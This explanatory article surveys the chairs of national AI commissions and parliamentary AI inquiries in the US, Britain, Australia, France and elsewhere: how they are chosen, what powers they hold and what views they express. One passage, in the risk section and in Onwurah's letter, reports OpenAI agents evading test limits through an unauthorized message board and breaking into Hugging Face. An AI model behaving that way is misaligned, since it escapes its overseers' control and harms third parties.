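# Chairs of national AI commissions and parliamentary AI inquiries

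## Kinds of AI commission and inquiry, and how their chairs are chosen

Since 2017, many governments and parliaments have set up bodies to study artificial intelligence (AI). Most are temporary. Their members question witnesses, read written submissions, publish a report with recommendations and disband. A government or legislature then decides whether to act on the advice. The chair runs the meetings and usually presents the findings to ministers and journalists. Chairs have included career politicians, a former Google chief executive, an economist and a judge.

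In some countries the prime minister names the chair, and in others members of parliament elect the chair by secret ballot. The method determines whose goodwill a chair needs to get the job and keep it.

### Types of body

An expert commission consists mostly of outsiders appointed by a government or legislature. Examples include the US National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, and France's AI commission, which reported in 2024. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Written Testimony* to Congress, described the American commissioners as technologists, business executives, academic leaders and national security professionals. Members of such commissions know things that few legislators know, but they have no votes in the legislature, so someone else has to take up their proposals. The NSCAI tried to make that easier by drafting legislative text and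 executive orders.

A select committee is a group of sitting members of a parliament. Under the *Companion to the Standing Orders*, the procedural guide of Britain's House of Lords, an ad hoc committee ceases to exist once it has finished its task, while a sessional committee continues from one session to the next. In the House of Commons, permanent committees that scrutinise government departments have also examined AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) is the first in a planned series of reports on AI safety. The chair of a permanent committee can return to the subject and follow up with the minister after a report, while the chair of an ad hoc committee no longer has a committee through which to do so.

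Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, has a hybrid called the Enquete commission, in which members of parliament and outside experts write the report together. The experts are full members, whereas a select committee would hear them as witnesses.

Two other types exist mainly to produce legislation. Party leaders in the US Congress have convened forums and task forces, such as the House task force of 2024, whose members can recommend bills but cannot formally amend them or send them to a vote. Brazil's Senate has used a committee of jurists, in which lawyers and judges write a draft bill that senators can take up or ignore.

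### How each type gets its chair

The 2018 US statute divided the power of appointment among many officials. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018), a law firm's summary, describes a body of up to fifteen people chosen by members of the administration and the chairs of congressional committees. The NSCAI list of commissioners also names the politician who nominated each one. Mac Thornberry, a Republican who then chaired the House Armed Services Committee, nominated Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google. Jack Reed, then the senior Democrat on the equivalent Senate committee, nominated Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary. The statute had the commissioners elect a chair and vice chair from among themselves, and Doubleday (2019), in *Former Google CEO selected to lead National Security Commission on AI*, reported that Schmidt had become chair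 and Work vice chair. Schmidt was already chairing the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon.

France's process was simpler because the prime minister alone chose the chairs. Élisabeth Borne launched the country's AI commission in September 2023 and named two co-chairs, the economist Philippe Aghion and the technology executive Anne Bouverot.

The House of Commons has the most elaborate procedure. Under the standing order in the UK Parliament's *Election of select committee chairs* (2022), the Speaker first tells the party leaders how many chairs each party should hold, in proportion to its seats. The parties then divide the committees among themselves, and the House approves the division. Only members of the party that holds a chair may stand for it. A candidate needs the signatures of fifteen MPs from that party, or a tenth of its MPs if that is fewer, and may add up to five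 from outside the party. The whole House then votes by secret ballot, ranking the candidates.

Until 2010 the committees normally chose their own chairs, and because government members usually had the majority, the government's whips (its party managers) had considerable influence over the result. The Hansard Society, a research charity, counts the 2010 change among the most visible reforms of its period in its guide *How are Select Committee Chairs elected?* A chair from the governing party now has to win over MPs of every party. Many candidates face no opponent, however. The society counted 17 uncontested elections out of 28 at the start of the 2017 parliament and 13 out of 28 in 2019. Joint committees, which draw members from both Houses, still choose their own chairs. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, for example, ran an AI inquiry from 2025 to 2026.

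The House of Lords chooses the topic of a special inquiry before it appoints the members. Each year, according to Randall's Monitoring's *Lords Special Inquiry Committees* (2025), the Liaison Committee invites peers to propose topics and judges them against set criteria, including whether a topic makes good use of members' knowledge and complements the work of existing committees. The House then appoints the members. The June 2017 motion that created the Lords AI committee, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Membership Motions* (2017), named its members "as proposed by the Committee of Selection", with Lord Clement-Jones as chairman. The standing order that UK Parliament (2025) publishes still allows the Committee of Selection to propose a chair to the House, and peers do not campaign against one another for the post.

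Australian parliamentarians settle how a committee's chair is chosen in the resolution that creates the committee. One motion, for a joint committee on the centenary of Parliament in Canberra, named both the chair and the deputy chair (Australian House of Representatives, *Votes & Proceedings*, 2026). Both Houses set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026 (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). The idea came from the opposition. In *Joint Statement*, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) welcomed the government's support for what they called their own side's initiative. Jo Briskey of the governing Labor party nevertheless became chair, and the Liberal senator Jonathon Duniam became deputy. The deputy does not always come from the main opposition party. A 2024 Senate inquiry into AI had a Labor senator as chair and a Green as deputy,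 according to the Parliament of Australia's *Members* page.

When the Bundestag created its AI commission in 2018, its rules of procedure required it to set up an Enquete commission if a quarter of its members asked for one. The parliamentary groups nominated the members by agreement, or in proportion to their strength if they could not agree, and they also agreed which group would provide the chair. Agreements over chairs can break down. In *Erfolglose Organklage bzgl der Besetzung von Ausschussvorsitzen im Deutschen Bundestag* (2024), the Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, rejected a complaint about how the Bundestag elects and removes the chairs of its ordinary committees, but affirmed that every group has a right to a fair and loyal application of the rules.

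Legislative leaders choose the chairs of bodies that prepare laws. The Speaker and the minority leader each picked one co-chair of the 2024 US House task force, and the president of Brazil's Senate named a senior judge to lead the commission of jurists.

### What a chair can and cannot do

Much of a chair's influence comes before the report is written. Together with the members and staff, the chair shapes the list of witnesses and the order in which they appear. The order matters because later witnesses can face harder questions based on earlier evidence. In October 2026 Liam Byrne's Commons committee opened its AI inquiry with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Members then put that evidence directly to current representatives of both companies, along with Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's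 *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, complained in a newspaper that the Australian joint committee had gone easy on Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive. When Walsh later appeared as a witness, Duniam demanded to know why he had not sent the committee the tougher questions he wanted asked (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*).

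Chairs can also act between reports. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) is a letter of 4 September from Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, to the minister for AI. Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient after OpenAI's software agents had escaped their test limits and hacked another company. She gave the minister two weeks to answer and said she would publish the exchange. Such a letter has no legal force, but publishing it lets the public see if the minister ignores it.

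The chair has less control over the report than the title suggests. In the Commons the chair normally brings a draft, the members go through it paragraph by paragraph, and the chair votes only to break a tie. A chair cannot publish a committee report that the members have not agreed. When the Australian committee sent the prime minister an open letter of early advice in October 2026, Briskey told reporters that not every member agreed with the overall approach but that they had reached consensus on the letter. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) also reports that David Pocock, an independent senator on the committee, accused an adviser to the prime minister of marking up the recommendations beforehand. Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was working independently. The news agency AAP saw the marked copy, which had the word "fine" beside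 some passages, so it is reasonable to ask how independent of the government a chair from the governing party can be.

Members of a Commons committee can remove an elected chair. The rule in the UK Parliament's *Resignation or removal of chairs of select committees* (2010) requires ten sitting days' notice and either an undisputed decision or a majority of the whole membership. That majority must include at least two members of the largest party on the committee and one from another party. Members cannot move to remove the chair in the first six months after the chair's election.

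A chair speaks for the whole body once it has agreed on its text. Schmidt and three other commissioners told Congress in March 2021 that they had come "on behalf of the full group of commissioners". No chair can bind a government. The Australian committee finished in November 2026 with more than 40 recommendations, but none of them is law, as Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* points out.

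### Dissent and the government's reply

Members who are outvoted can often publish their disagreement. In Australia they attach a dissenting report. Pocock's ran to 69 pages, and the Communist Party of Australia's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the party's newspaper, summarises the main points: a 5% levy on the revenue of data centres, a pause on approving new ones until strict rules are in place, and no change to copyright law without the consent of most rights holders. Pocock thought the two major parties were not taking the risks of AI seriously. British select committees have no separate dissenting reports, but a member can propose an alternative draft, which the clerks record in the formal minutes along with the votes.

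Governments are usually expected to reply to an inquiry's report, though they may reply late or reject its recommendations. British ministers have two months to respond, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The Australian Senate expects a response within three months, but the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the Senate's November 2024 AI report on 1 April 2026, about sixteen months later. By then it had already published its own national AI plan.

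### The risks under discussion

Chairs and committees use the word "risk" for several things. One is present harms, which AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, fraud with cloned voices, and errors. The Parliament of Australia's *Terms of reference* for the 2024 Senate inquiry listed "bias, discrimination and error". The British human rights committee heard about sexualised deepfakes (fabricated images) of women and girls, and about prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people.

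Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm. Fraud and deepfakes count too, but inquiries tend to reserve the word for more serious cases. Byrne's committee cited Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot readily stop or correct it. The incident in Onwurah's letter is a limited example. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorized message board. They also broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data.

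Either misuse or loss of control could in principle lead to a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People can worry about catastrophic risk without believing in existential risk, so a chair who calls for safeguards against loss of control has not necessarily endorsed the idea that AI might end the human race.

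National security bodies also worry about falling behind. Schmidt and colleagues warned Congress that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and they wanted AI systems deployed sooner. Someone who fears extinction from AI might well think that advice increases the danger.

### Telling a chair's view from a report's

The wording of a report is weak evidence of what its chair believes, because the members have to agree on it, the terms of reference limit it, and staff and advisers write much of it. The chair may also change during the inquiry. Lord Alton was chairing the human rights inquiry in the autumn of 2025. In *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* (Alton 2025), he said he had quoted warnings about existential threats by the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer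 scientist who argues that people will be unable to control very advanced AI, was a witness at a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing. The final report appeared in September 2026 under a different chair, Alex Sobel, and its summary concentrates on discrimination, privacy and redress. That focus does not show that Alton had no fears about existential threats, and his fears cannot be assumed to be the committee's.

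A chair's comment in a press release is somewhat better evidence because it carries one person's name, but it also exists to promote the agreed report. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), Sobel called the country unprepared for the consequences of AI "however potentially dire they may be", then repeated the committee's call for new legislation and a single regulator. Byrne spoke at the launch of his inquiry, five weeks before his committee reported, so his remarks were not based on an agreed text. He said that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control". But the phrase about "catastrophic risks" in the same comment described what whistleblowers had told the committee, and it would be rash to count it as his own forecast.

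Speeches, signed statements and later bills are even better evidence of a chair's own views. In 2023 Ted Lieu, who co-led the 2024 House task force, signed a one-sentence public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lord Clement-Jones introduced a bill on automated decisions by public authorities in 2024, years after his committee had disbanded, and didn't need any colleague to approve the wording. Bills are an imperfect guide, because a sensible legislator drafts what might pass. A narrow bill on present harms is good evidence that its sponsor cares about them, but not that the sponsor dismisses larger risks.

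## Expert commissions and advisory councils, from the United States to India

Governments that want expert advice on AI usually look for a chair who knows the industry. That is sensible, but such people often have money in the industry, or at least want it to grow. The US commission got more of its advice into law than most of its foreign counterparts, and its chair had unusually large investments in AI.

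### The US National Security Commission on AI

Eric Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Eric E. Schmidt*. Robert Work was a Marine officer for 27 years and deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017. In 2017 he signed the memo that started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage.

The chapters of NSCAI's *The Final Report*, published in March 2021, divide evenly between defending the country and winning a technology competition. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research and called it a "modest down payment". They also wanted perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip making, because a single plant 110 miles across the water from China made the vast majority of the most advanced chips.

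They thought the shortage of skilled staff was the government's biggest obstacle. They proposed a Digital Service Academy to train technologists as seriously as the country trains military officers, and a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House to set strategy. They also wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Schmidt and colleagues told Congress that for the armed forces this meant shared digital infrastructure, a digitally literate workforce, faster purchasing and retiring older systems that would be of little use in a war fought with AI.

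Schmidt and his fellow commissioners argued that a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons was neither feasible nor in America's interests. They thought that well-designed and well-tested autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war, provided a human commander or operator authorised their use. They made an exception for nuclear weapons, and wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise a nuclear strike and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

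Work argued more bluntly for autonomous weapons. According to Reuters, he told a commission meeting in January 2021 that they should make fewer mistakes than soldiers do in identifying targets, and that it was "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis". Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected that the commission's focus on competing with China and Russia would encourage an arms race. Both could be right, because machines might identify targets better than soldiers do, while opposing armies of them might still escalate a crisis faster than either government wanted. The commission itself warned that unchecked use of these weapons could increase the risk of unintended escalation.

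Congress put a number of the commission's earlier recommendations into the defence act of January 2021, before the final report came out. The Senate's version of a later defence act added $75 million to implement others, according to Warren (2022). The biggest success was on chips, where the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies, slightly more than Schmidt and Work had asked for. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, an investigation by a watchdog critical of Schmidt, concluded that he and his proxies played a major role in shaping the law. The chip companies were lobbying for the same subsidies, so it is hard to say how much difference he made.

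Other proposals made less progress. By the end of 2024 Congress had created neither the council nor the academy. The commission's target of $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research had still not been met when Senate leaders took it up in their 2024 roadmap. The nuclear proposal was partly fulfilled in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Whether the armed forces were "AI-ready" in 2025 is hard to judge, because the commission set no clear standard for the term.

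### Schmidt's investments

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary to complain about Schmidt's conflicts of interest. Citing press reports, she said that his venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed companies with multimillion-dollar federal contracts, and that some of the investments and awards dated from his time as chair. Schmidt had also put his own money into Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI. He had disclosed that investment to the government, but the public learned of it only later. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, accused him in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* of pursuing personal and business ties with Chinese AI while warning Americans about it.

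A spokesperson for Schmidt told CNBC in 2022 that he had followed all the rules, and CNBC reported no indication that he had broken any. But Warren was also objecting to the rules themselves, which let a chair recommend spending that could benefit his own investments without disclosing those investments to the public.

In October 2026, the size of a much larger holding, Schmidt's stake of about 1% in Anthropic, became public. Fore (2026), in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*, valued the stake at about $20 billion if the company goes public at its target price. Schmidt had invested tens of millions of dollars in Anthropic's first major funding round, according to The Straits Times' *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt’s 1% Anthropic stake* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* that the company was then worth $461 million.

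Anthropic announced that round in May 2021, two months after the final report and about four months before the commission closed. There is no sign that Schmidt wrote the report with such a young company in mind. Still, he was buying into an AI developer while he was chair, and he had just told Congress to expect "hundreds of billions" in federal spending.

After the commission closed, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to carry on similar work, and Work joined its board of advisors. The project let them keep pressing their case without Congress renewing a mandate. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, noted that a Schmidt family fund paid for the project and called it a "privatized version" of the commission. The project's first report came out in September 2022, when the two men took questions from reporters in Cyber Media Forum's *Dr. Eric Schmidt, chair of the Board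 of Advisors, and Robert Work* (2022).

### What Schmidt has said since

In 2021 Schmidt and Work wrote that America "must win the AI competition" with China. By 2025 Schmidt thought an attempt to win outright could be disastrous. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival build AI far beyond human ability, because the rival might dominate everyone else or lose control of the system. They expected threatened states to sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, in the extreme, by bombing data centres.

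"Superintelligence Strategy" called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and opposed a crash government programme to build superintelligence. It still called for America to compete on chips and military AI, and to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. The weak point is detection, because deterrence works only if each side can see how close the other is and stop it in time, and a well-hidden project might prevent both.

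Schmidt appears to expect such systems fairly soon. The organisers' summary of his keynote, in RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt*, gives his estimate for AI to transform the world as about six years, compared with three for many of the people building it. It also lists using weaker systems to contain superintelligence among his topics. In a 2026 talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he described how a company might run a million AI researchers at once, each improving the next generation, until progress turned sharply upward. He attributed the forecast of two to three years to "San Francisco", so quoting it as his would be a mistake.

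His remarks on 22 October 2026 were more cheerful. He said that China had narrowed the gap in AI to about six months, that it was not America's enemy and that the rivalry was not zero-sum, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper and had an incentive to quote his friendliest remarks. Still, the remarks fit the 2025 paper better than the 2021 letter, which called China "our principal strategic competitor".

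In November he complained that the industry markets its benefits badly and dwells on the negatives, as TechRadar's *‘Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits'* reports. Someone can believe both that AI is dangerous and that people underrate its benefits, but a listener might still want to know about the Anthropic stake. He has been less reassuring about jobs. Fore quotes his guess that a company of 10,000 people has "a couple of thousand" it does not need.

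### France: Villani, then Bouverot and Aghion

France has asked for this kind of advice twice. Cédric Villani, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2010 and entered parliament in 2017 for Emmanuel Macron's party, led the first mission. His report of March 2018 proposed a network of AI research institutes, better pay for public researchers, and a focus on health, transport, the environment and defence. The risks he discussed were mostly biased or opaque algorithms and dependence on foreign platforms. Within days, Macron promised €1.5 billion, and four institutes opened in 2019. The Court of Accounts, France's state auditor, reviewed the national AI strategy in November 2025. It judged the research more favourably than the spread of AI into ordinary businesses and public services, which it found slow.

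Anne Bouverot and Philippe Aghion chaired the second body, the 2023–2024 commission. Bouverot has a doctorate in computer science, spent years at the telecoms company Orange and later ran the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Aghion studies economic growth through "creative destruction", in which new technologies and firms displace old ones, and shared the 2025 Nobel prize for that work.

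Their March 2024 report made 25 recommendations and put the public cost at about €5 billion a year for five years. The commission wanted a €10 billion investment fund, much more computing power in France and Europe, easier access to data, and fewer administrative rules for public AI researchers. It also proposed a world AI organisation that would help check AI systems and set standards for them.

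The commissioners warned against excessive pessimism and excessive optimism, and expected neither mass unemployment nor an automatic jump in growth. They worried most about France missing the economic benefits. Their proposal for a world body suggests they took the international risks fairly seriously, but catastrophe was not their main concern.

The report drew a published rebuttal, the *Contre-expertise*, and the commission's membership left it open to criticism. The members included Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI developer Mistral; Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; and Cédric O, a former digital minister with a stake in Mistral. A commission can hardly understand AI companies without talking to them, but this one could have heard them as witnesses, as a select committee would, and kept them out of the drafting.

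The government acted on parts of the programme. Macron announced €400 million for AI training and research centres in May 2024, and France set up a national institute for AI evaluation and security in early 2025. Bouverot became Macron's special envoy for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. The organisers put investment and public-interest uses of AI ahead of the safety concerns that had dominated the first such summit, in Britain. At the opening, Bouverot warned that AI's energy use was on an unsustainable path.

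Aghion has remained optimistic about growth. In 2024 he and Simon Bunel estimated that AI could add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Daron Acemoglu, another Nobel laureate, had put the gain at less than a tenth of a point a year. The estimates differ largely because Aghion and Bunel reasoned partly from the effects of electricity and computers, while Acemoglu added up the tasks he thought AI could do profitably within ten years. AI systems have since become much more capable, which makes Acemoglu's figure look too low, though national statistics do not yet show which estimate is closer.

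In Public Sénat's *Philippe Aghion, un Nobel optimiste*, in September 2026, Aghion discussed AI as a new industrial revolution that threatens jobs but promises growth. In November he urged the European Union to encourage new AI companies, loosen its limits on state aid and protect workers better, according to Euronews' *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says* (2026). Worker protection follows from his theory because, if growth comes from destroying old jobs, people who can't move into new ones will vote to stop it.

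Other economists sounded more alarmed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement, released on 13 July with more than 200 signatories, which warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The statement called for research and new institutions so that AI complements workers. Sixteen Nobel laureates signed it, including Acemoglu. The announcement mentions neither Aghion nor Schmidt, so it does not indicate either man's view.

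### Commissions about catching up: Sweden, Japan and India

In December 2023 the Swedish government chose a businessman, Carl-Henric Svanberg, to chair its AI commission. He had been chief executive of Ericsson and had chaired BP and Volvo. He delivered the report in November 2024, more than six months early, because he thought Sweden was already falling behind. It contained 75 proposals costing about 12.5 billion kronor over five years, including a shared "AI workshop" where public agencies could build and use AI tools. The government asked the tax and social insurance agencies to start on the workshop. Svanberg's best-known warnings are about lost competitiveness, and he has made no prominent statement on catastrophic risk.

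Yutaka Matsuo, a machine-learning professor at the University of Tokyo, has chaired Japan's AI Strategy Council since it began in May 2023. In its first paper, the council urged the government to promote AI while addressing leaks of confidential information, crime, disinformation and job losses. Matsuo also chaired the study group behind the AI Promotion Act of 2025, which relies on guidance and cooperation and contains no fines. In a 2015 book, he dismissed the idea of AI conquering humanity as a fantasy at that time, but he wrote this long before ChatGPT and it may not reflect his current view.

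The AI project team of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party published an influential white paper in April 2023. Its chair, Masaaki Taira, later became digital minister. Takuya Hirai, who is sometimes mistaken for the team's chair, headed the party's digital policy headquarters, which included the team. Both men wanted Japan to adopt AI quickly. The party's 2024 white paper set the goal of making Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world.

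India's commerce ministry appointed its AI task force in August 2017 under V. Kamakoti, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras who designs processors and now directs the institute. The task force's 2018 report treated AI as both a source of growth and a way to solve social problems at scale in areas such as farming and health care. Its main proposal was a national AI mission with a budget of 1,200 crore (12 billion) rupees over five years. India did not approve such a mission until March 2024, with a budget more than eight times as large. Kamakoti has made no prominent statement on catastrophic risk.

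### Commissions about ethics: Germany, Italy and a second American committee

The German government wanted its Data Ethics Commission to propose rules, so it picked an ethicist, Christiane Woopen, and a lawyer, Christiane Wendehorst, to lead it. Woopen had chaired the German Ethics Council, and Wendehorst is a law professor in Vienna. In October 2019 they presented a five-level scale for algorithmic systems. Systems with little potential for harm would need no special rules, those at higher levels would face stricter duties, and the law would ban those at the top. The European Union's AI Act later used a similar four-level approach, although others were working on the idea too. The commission concentrated on harms such as discrimination and manipulation, and neither chair is known for a position on extinction risk.

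Italy's commission on AI and the news media lost its first chair within three months. Giuliano Amato, twice prime minister and later president of the Constitutional Court, took the post in October 2023. In January 2024, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni told reporters that his appointment had not been her initiative. He resigned the same day and gave her remark as the reason.

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI, replaced him. His commission's report dealt with disinformation, copyright and ways to trace AI-generated content. Italy's 2025 AI law addresses some of the same issues, including through a new offence for harmful deepfakes. Benanti's own concerns go much further than his commission's, and in October 2025 he signed a public call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and until the public supports it. Few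 other chairs of government AI commissions have endorsed anything so strong.

Miriam Vogel chaired the US National AI Advisory Committee from its start in 2022. She is a lawyer who worked in the Justice Department and now runs EqualAI, a non-profit that tries to reduce bias in AI. Her public work focuses on bias, accountability and trust rather than extinction risk. In its first annual report, in 2023, the committee urged the government to adopt a common framework for managing AI risks and to appoint senior officials responsible for it. Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained several similar measures, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

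## Parliamentary inquiries that advise governments: Britain, Australia, Ireland and Germany

Members of parliament who chair AI inquiries usually have far less money invested in the industry than Schmidt. They also tend to know less about it, so they have to learn from witnesses. They then have to get colleagues from rival parties to agree on a text. British committees have held AI inquiries for about a decade, and their advice has changed greatly. The Lords committee that reported in 2018 did not want an AI regulator. By the autumn of 2026, one committee wanted a regulator, and another wanted the government to have the power to stop a company deploying a dangerous model.

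### Britain from 2018 to 2024

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, spent most of his career as a commercial lawyer. According to UK Parliament's *Lord Clement-Jones*, he was legal director of the retail group Kingfisher and later London managing partner of DLA Piper, a large law firm. The Lords committee he chaired took nine months, read about 225 written submissions and published 74 recommendations in April 2018.

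The Lords committee's best-known proposals were five ethical principles, which UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee* lists in full. AI should serve the common good, be intelligible and fair, and respect people's privacy. Everyone should have a right to the education they need to flourish alongside AI, and nobody should give it autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people. The committee also wanted a growth fund for small companies, a review of big technology companies' control of data, and heavy public spending on retraining.

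They did not want a new regulator. In AI Business' *We Don't Think A Special AI Regulator Is The Way Forward* (2018), Clement-Jones said that the existing regulators of finance, competition and data protection already knew their fields and could apply the principles there. He thought the major risk was that the public would lose trust in AI, as it had in genetically modified food.

The Lords debated the report that November, and Parallel Parliament (2018) reproduces his speech. He told peers that the committee was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk", who had been warning of catastrophe, and that it thought, based on the evidence, that the risks could be avoided or managed. He gave the government's reply a "mixed scorecard". Ministers had accepted the ethical approach and committed to a national retraining scheme. But the health department gave only qualified support for transparency,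 and the defence ministry kept a definition of autonomous weapons that, he said, no other country shared.

In a Lords debate in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026), Clement-Jones went much further, asking for "binding legislation with clear mandates, not advisory powers" before anyone builds superintelligence. He cited researchers' warnings about losing control of AI systems, and spoke as a signatory of AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for governments to agree international limits on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. When the minister, Lord Leong, said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, Clement-Jones asked whether that gave developers a free pass.

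Leong's position was close to the one Clement-Jones's committee had taken in 2018. It made more sense then, when a typical AI system did one job and the regulator for that job could supervise it. A single model can now write software, give medical advice and help plan a cyberattack, and no sector regulator is responsible for the model as a whole.

Greg Clark was a Conservative business secretary before he chaired the Commons committee on science and technology. In August 2023 his committee published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, which listed twelve challenges in governing AI. Most concerned present or near-term problems such as privacy, copyright, employment and liability. The twelfth was the "existential challenge". The MPs wrote that if AI might be a major threat to human life, governance has to protect national security. Including this challenge was a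 change from 2018, though the conditional wording does not amount to predicting extinction.

The committee wanted a short AI bill that autumn, partly because an election was coming and a delay could leave Britain without a law for years. Rishi Sunak's government preferred to wait. Clark published his final report in May 2024, just after Sunak had called the election. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, he asked the next government to name publicly any developer that did not submit its models for safety testing before release. His committee also thought the £10 million ministers had promised to help regulators with AI was far too little. Clark left parliament at that election. The new Labour government promised legislation on the most powerful models in July 2024, but more than two years later it had not passed any.

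Lord Lisvane, who sits in the Lords without a party, chaired a committee on AI in weapon systems. As Robert Rogers, he had been Clerk of the House of Commons, its most senior official. In December 2023 the committee published *Proceed with Caution*, which urged ministers to define autonomous weapons, keep them under human control throughout their service lives, and lead international efforts to regulate them. It also called for Britain to prohibit AI in nuclear command and control, because an error or an attack on the system could start a nuclear war.

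In its February 2024 reply, the government repeated its promise that humans would control British nuclear weapons, but declined to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. Clement-Jones had complained in 2018 that the ministry's definition at the time was out of line with everyone else's. Without a definition, it is hard to tell which weapons any promise covers.

### Baroness Stowell and the likelihood of catastrophe

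Tina Stowell, a Conservative who had led the House of Lords and chaired the Charity Commission, was much less worried about catastrophe. Her committee examined large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and reported in February 2024. DIGIT quotes her as saying that Britain should not miss opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks".

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) estimates how likely the worst outcomes are, which most inquiries avoid doing. It concludes that existential risks are almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within a decade. Its threshold for a catastrophe is thousands of deaths in Britain and tens of billions in damage. It considers a catastrophe unlikely within three years but does not rule one out.

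The three years end in early 2027, and the short-term forecast looks right so far, but the ten-year forecast looks less reliable. Stowell's committee admitted that nobody had agreed on warning signs of a rapid and uncontrollable rise in AI capability, and called this a blind spot. By November 2026 the government's own AI Security Institute was telling the prime minister that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it stressed that the uncertainty was high.

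The committee still thought that unlikely risks needed precautions. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) noted that the peers recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact models". They also wanted accredited standards and common ways of auditing AI systems.

The peers also warned about regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees, and thought the risk was "real and growing". Officials often rely on large AI companies for expertise, and large companies can afford to comply with strict rules more easily than start-ups can. The committee wanted tighter checks on conflicts of interest and asked ministers to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy. That aim is in some tension with mandatory testing, which also costs companies money. Limiting the tests to the riskiest models would reduce the problem, because few small companies can afford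 to build such models.

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, replied that the government's approach was already in line with most of the recommendations. According to CoinGeek, critics found the response too weak on copyright and competition. The Lords did not debate the report until 21 November 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). By then the report was more than nine months old and the government had changed.

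### Britain in 2026: Alex Sobel and Liam Byrne

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP from Leeds who worked with social enterprises before he entered parliament, chaired the Joint Committee on Human Rights when it reported in September 2026. The committee's main complaint was that British law puts responsibility on the wrong people. An employer that buys an AI system to monitor its staff can be liable for the harm the system does, while the developer often passes the liability on. The buyer is usually less able than the developer to find or fix the fault.

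*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights made twenty recommendations, including a ban on AI that infers people's emotions and a duty on developers to check for risks to human rights. The committee also wanted prior approval for high-risk systems, lighter rules for low-risk ones, and a single regulator that could punish companies. It warned that having a "human in the loop" was not enough, because a person who approves whatever the computer recommends is not really making the decision.

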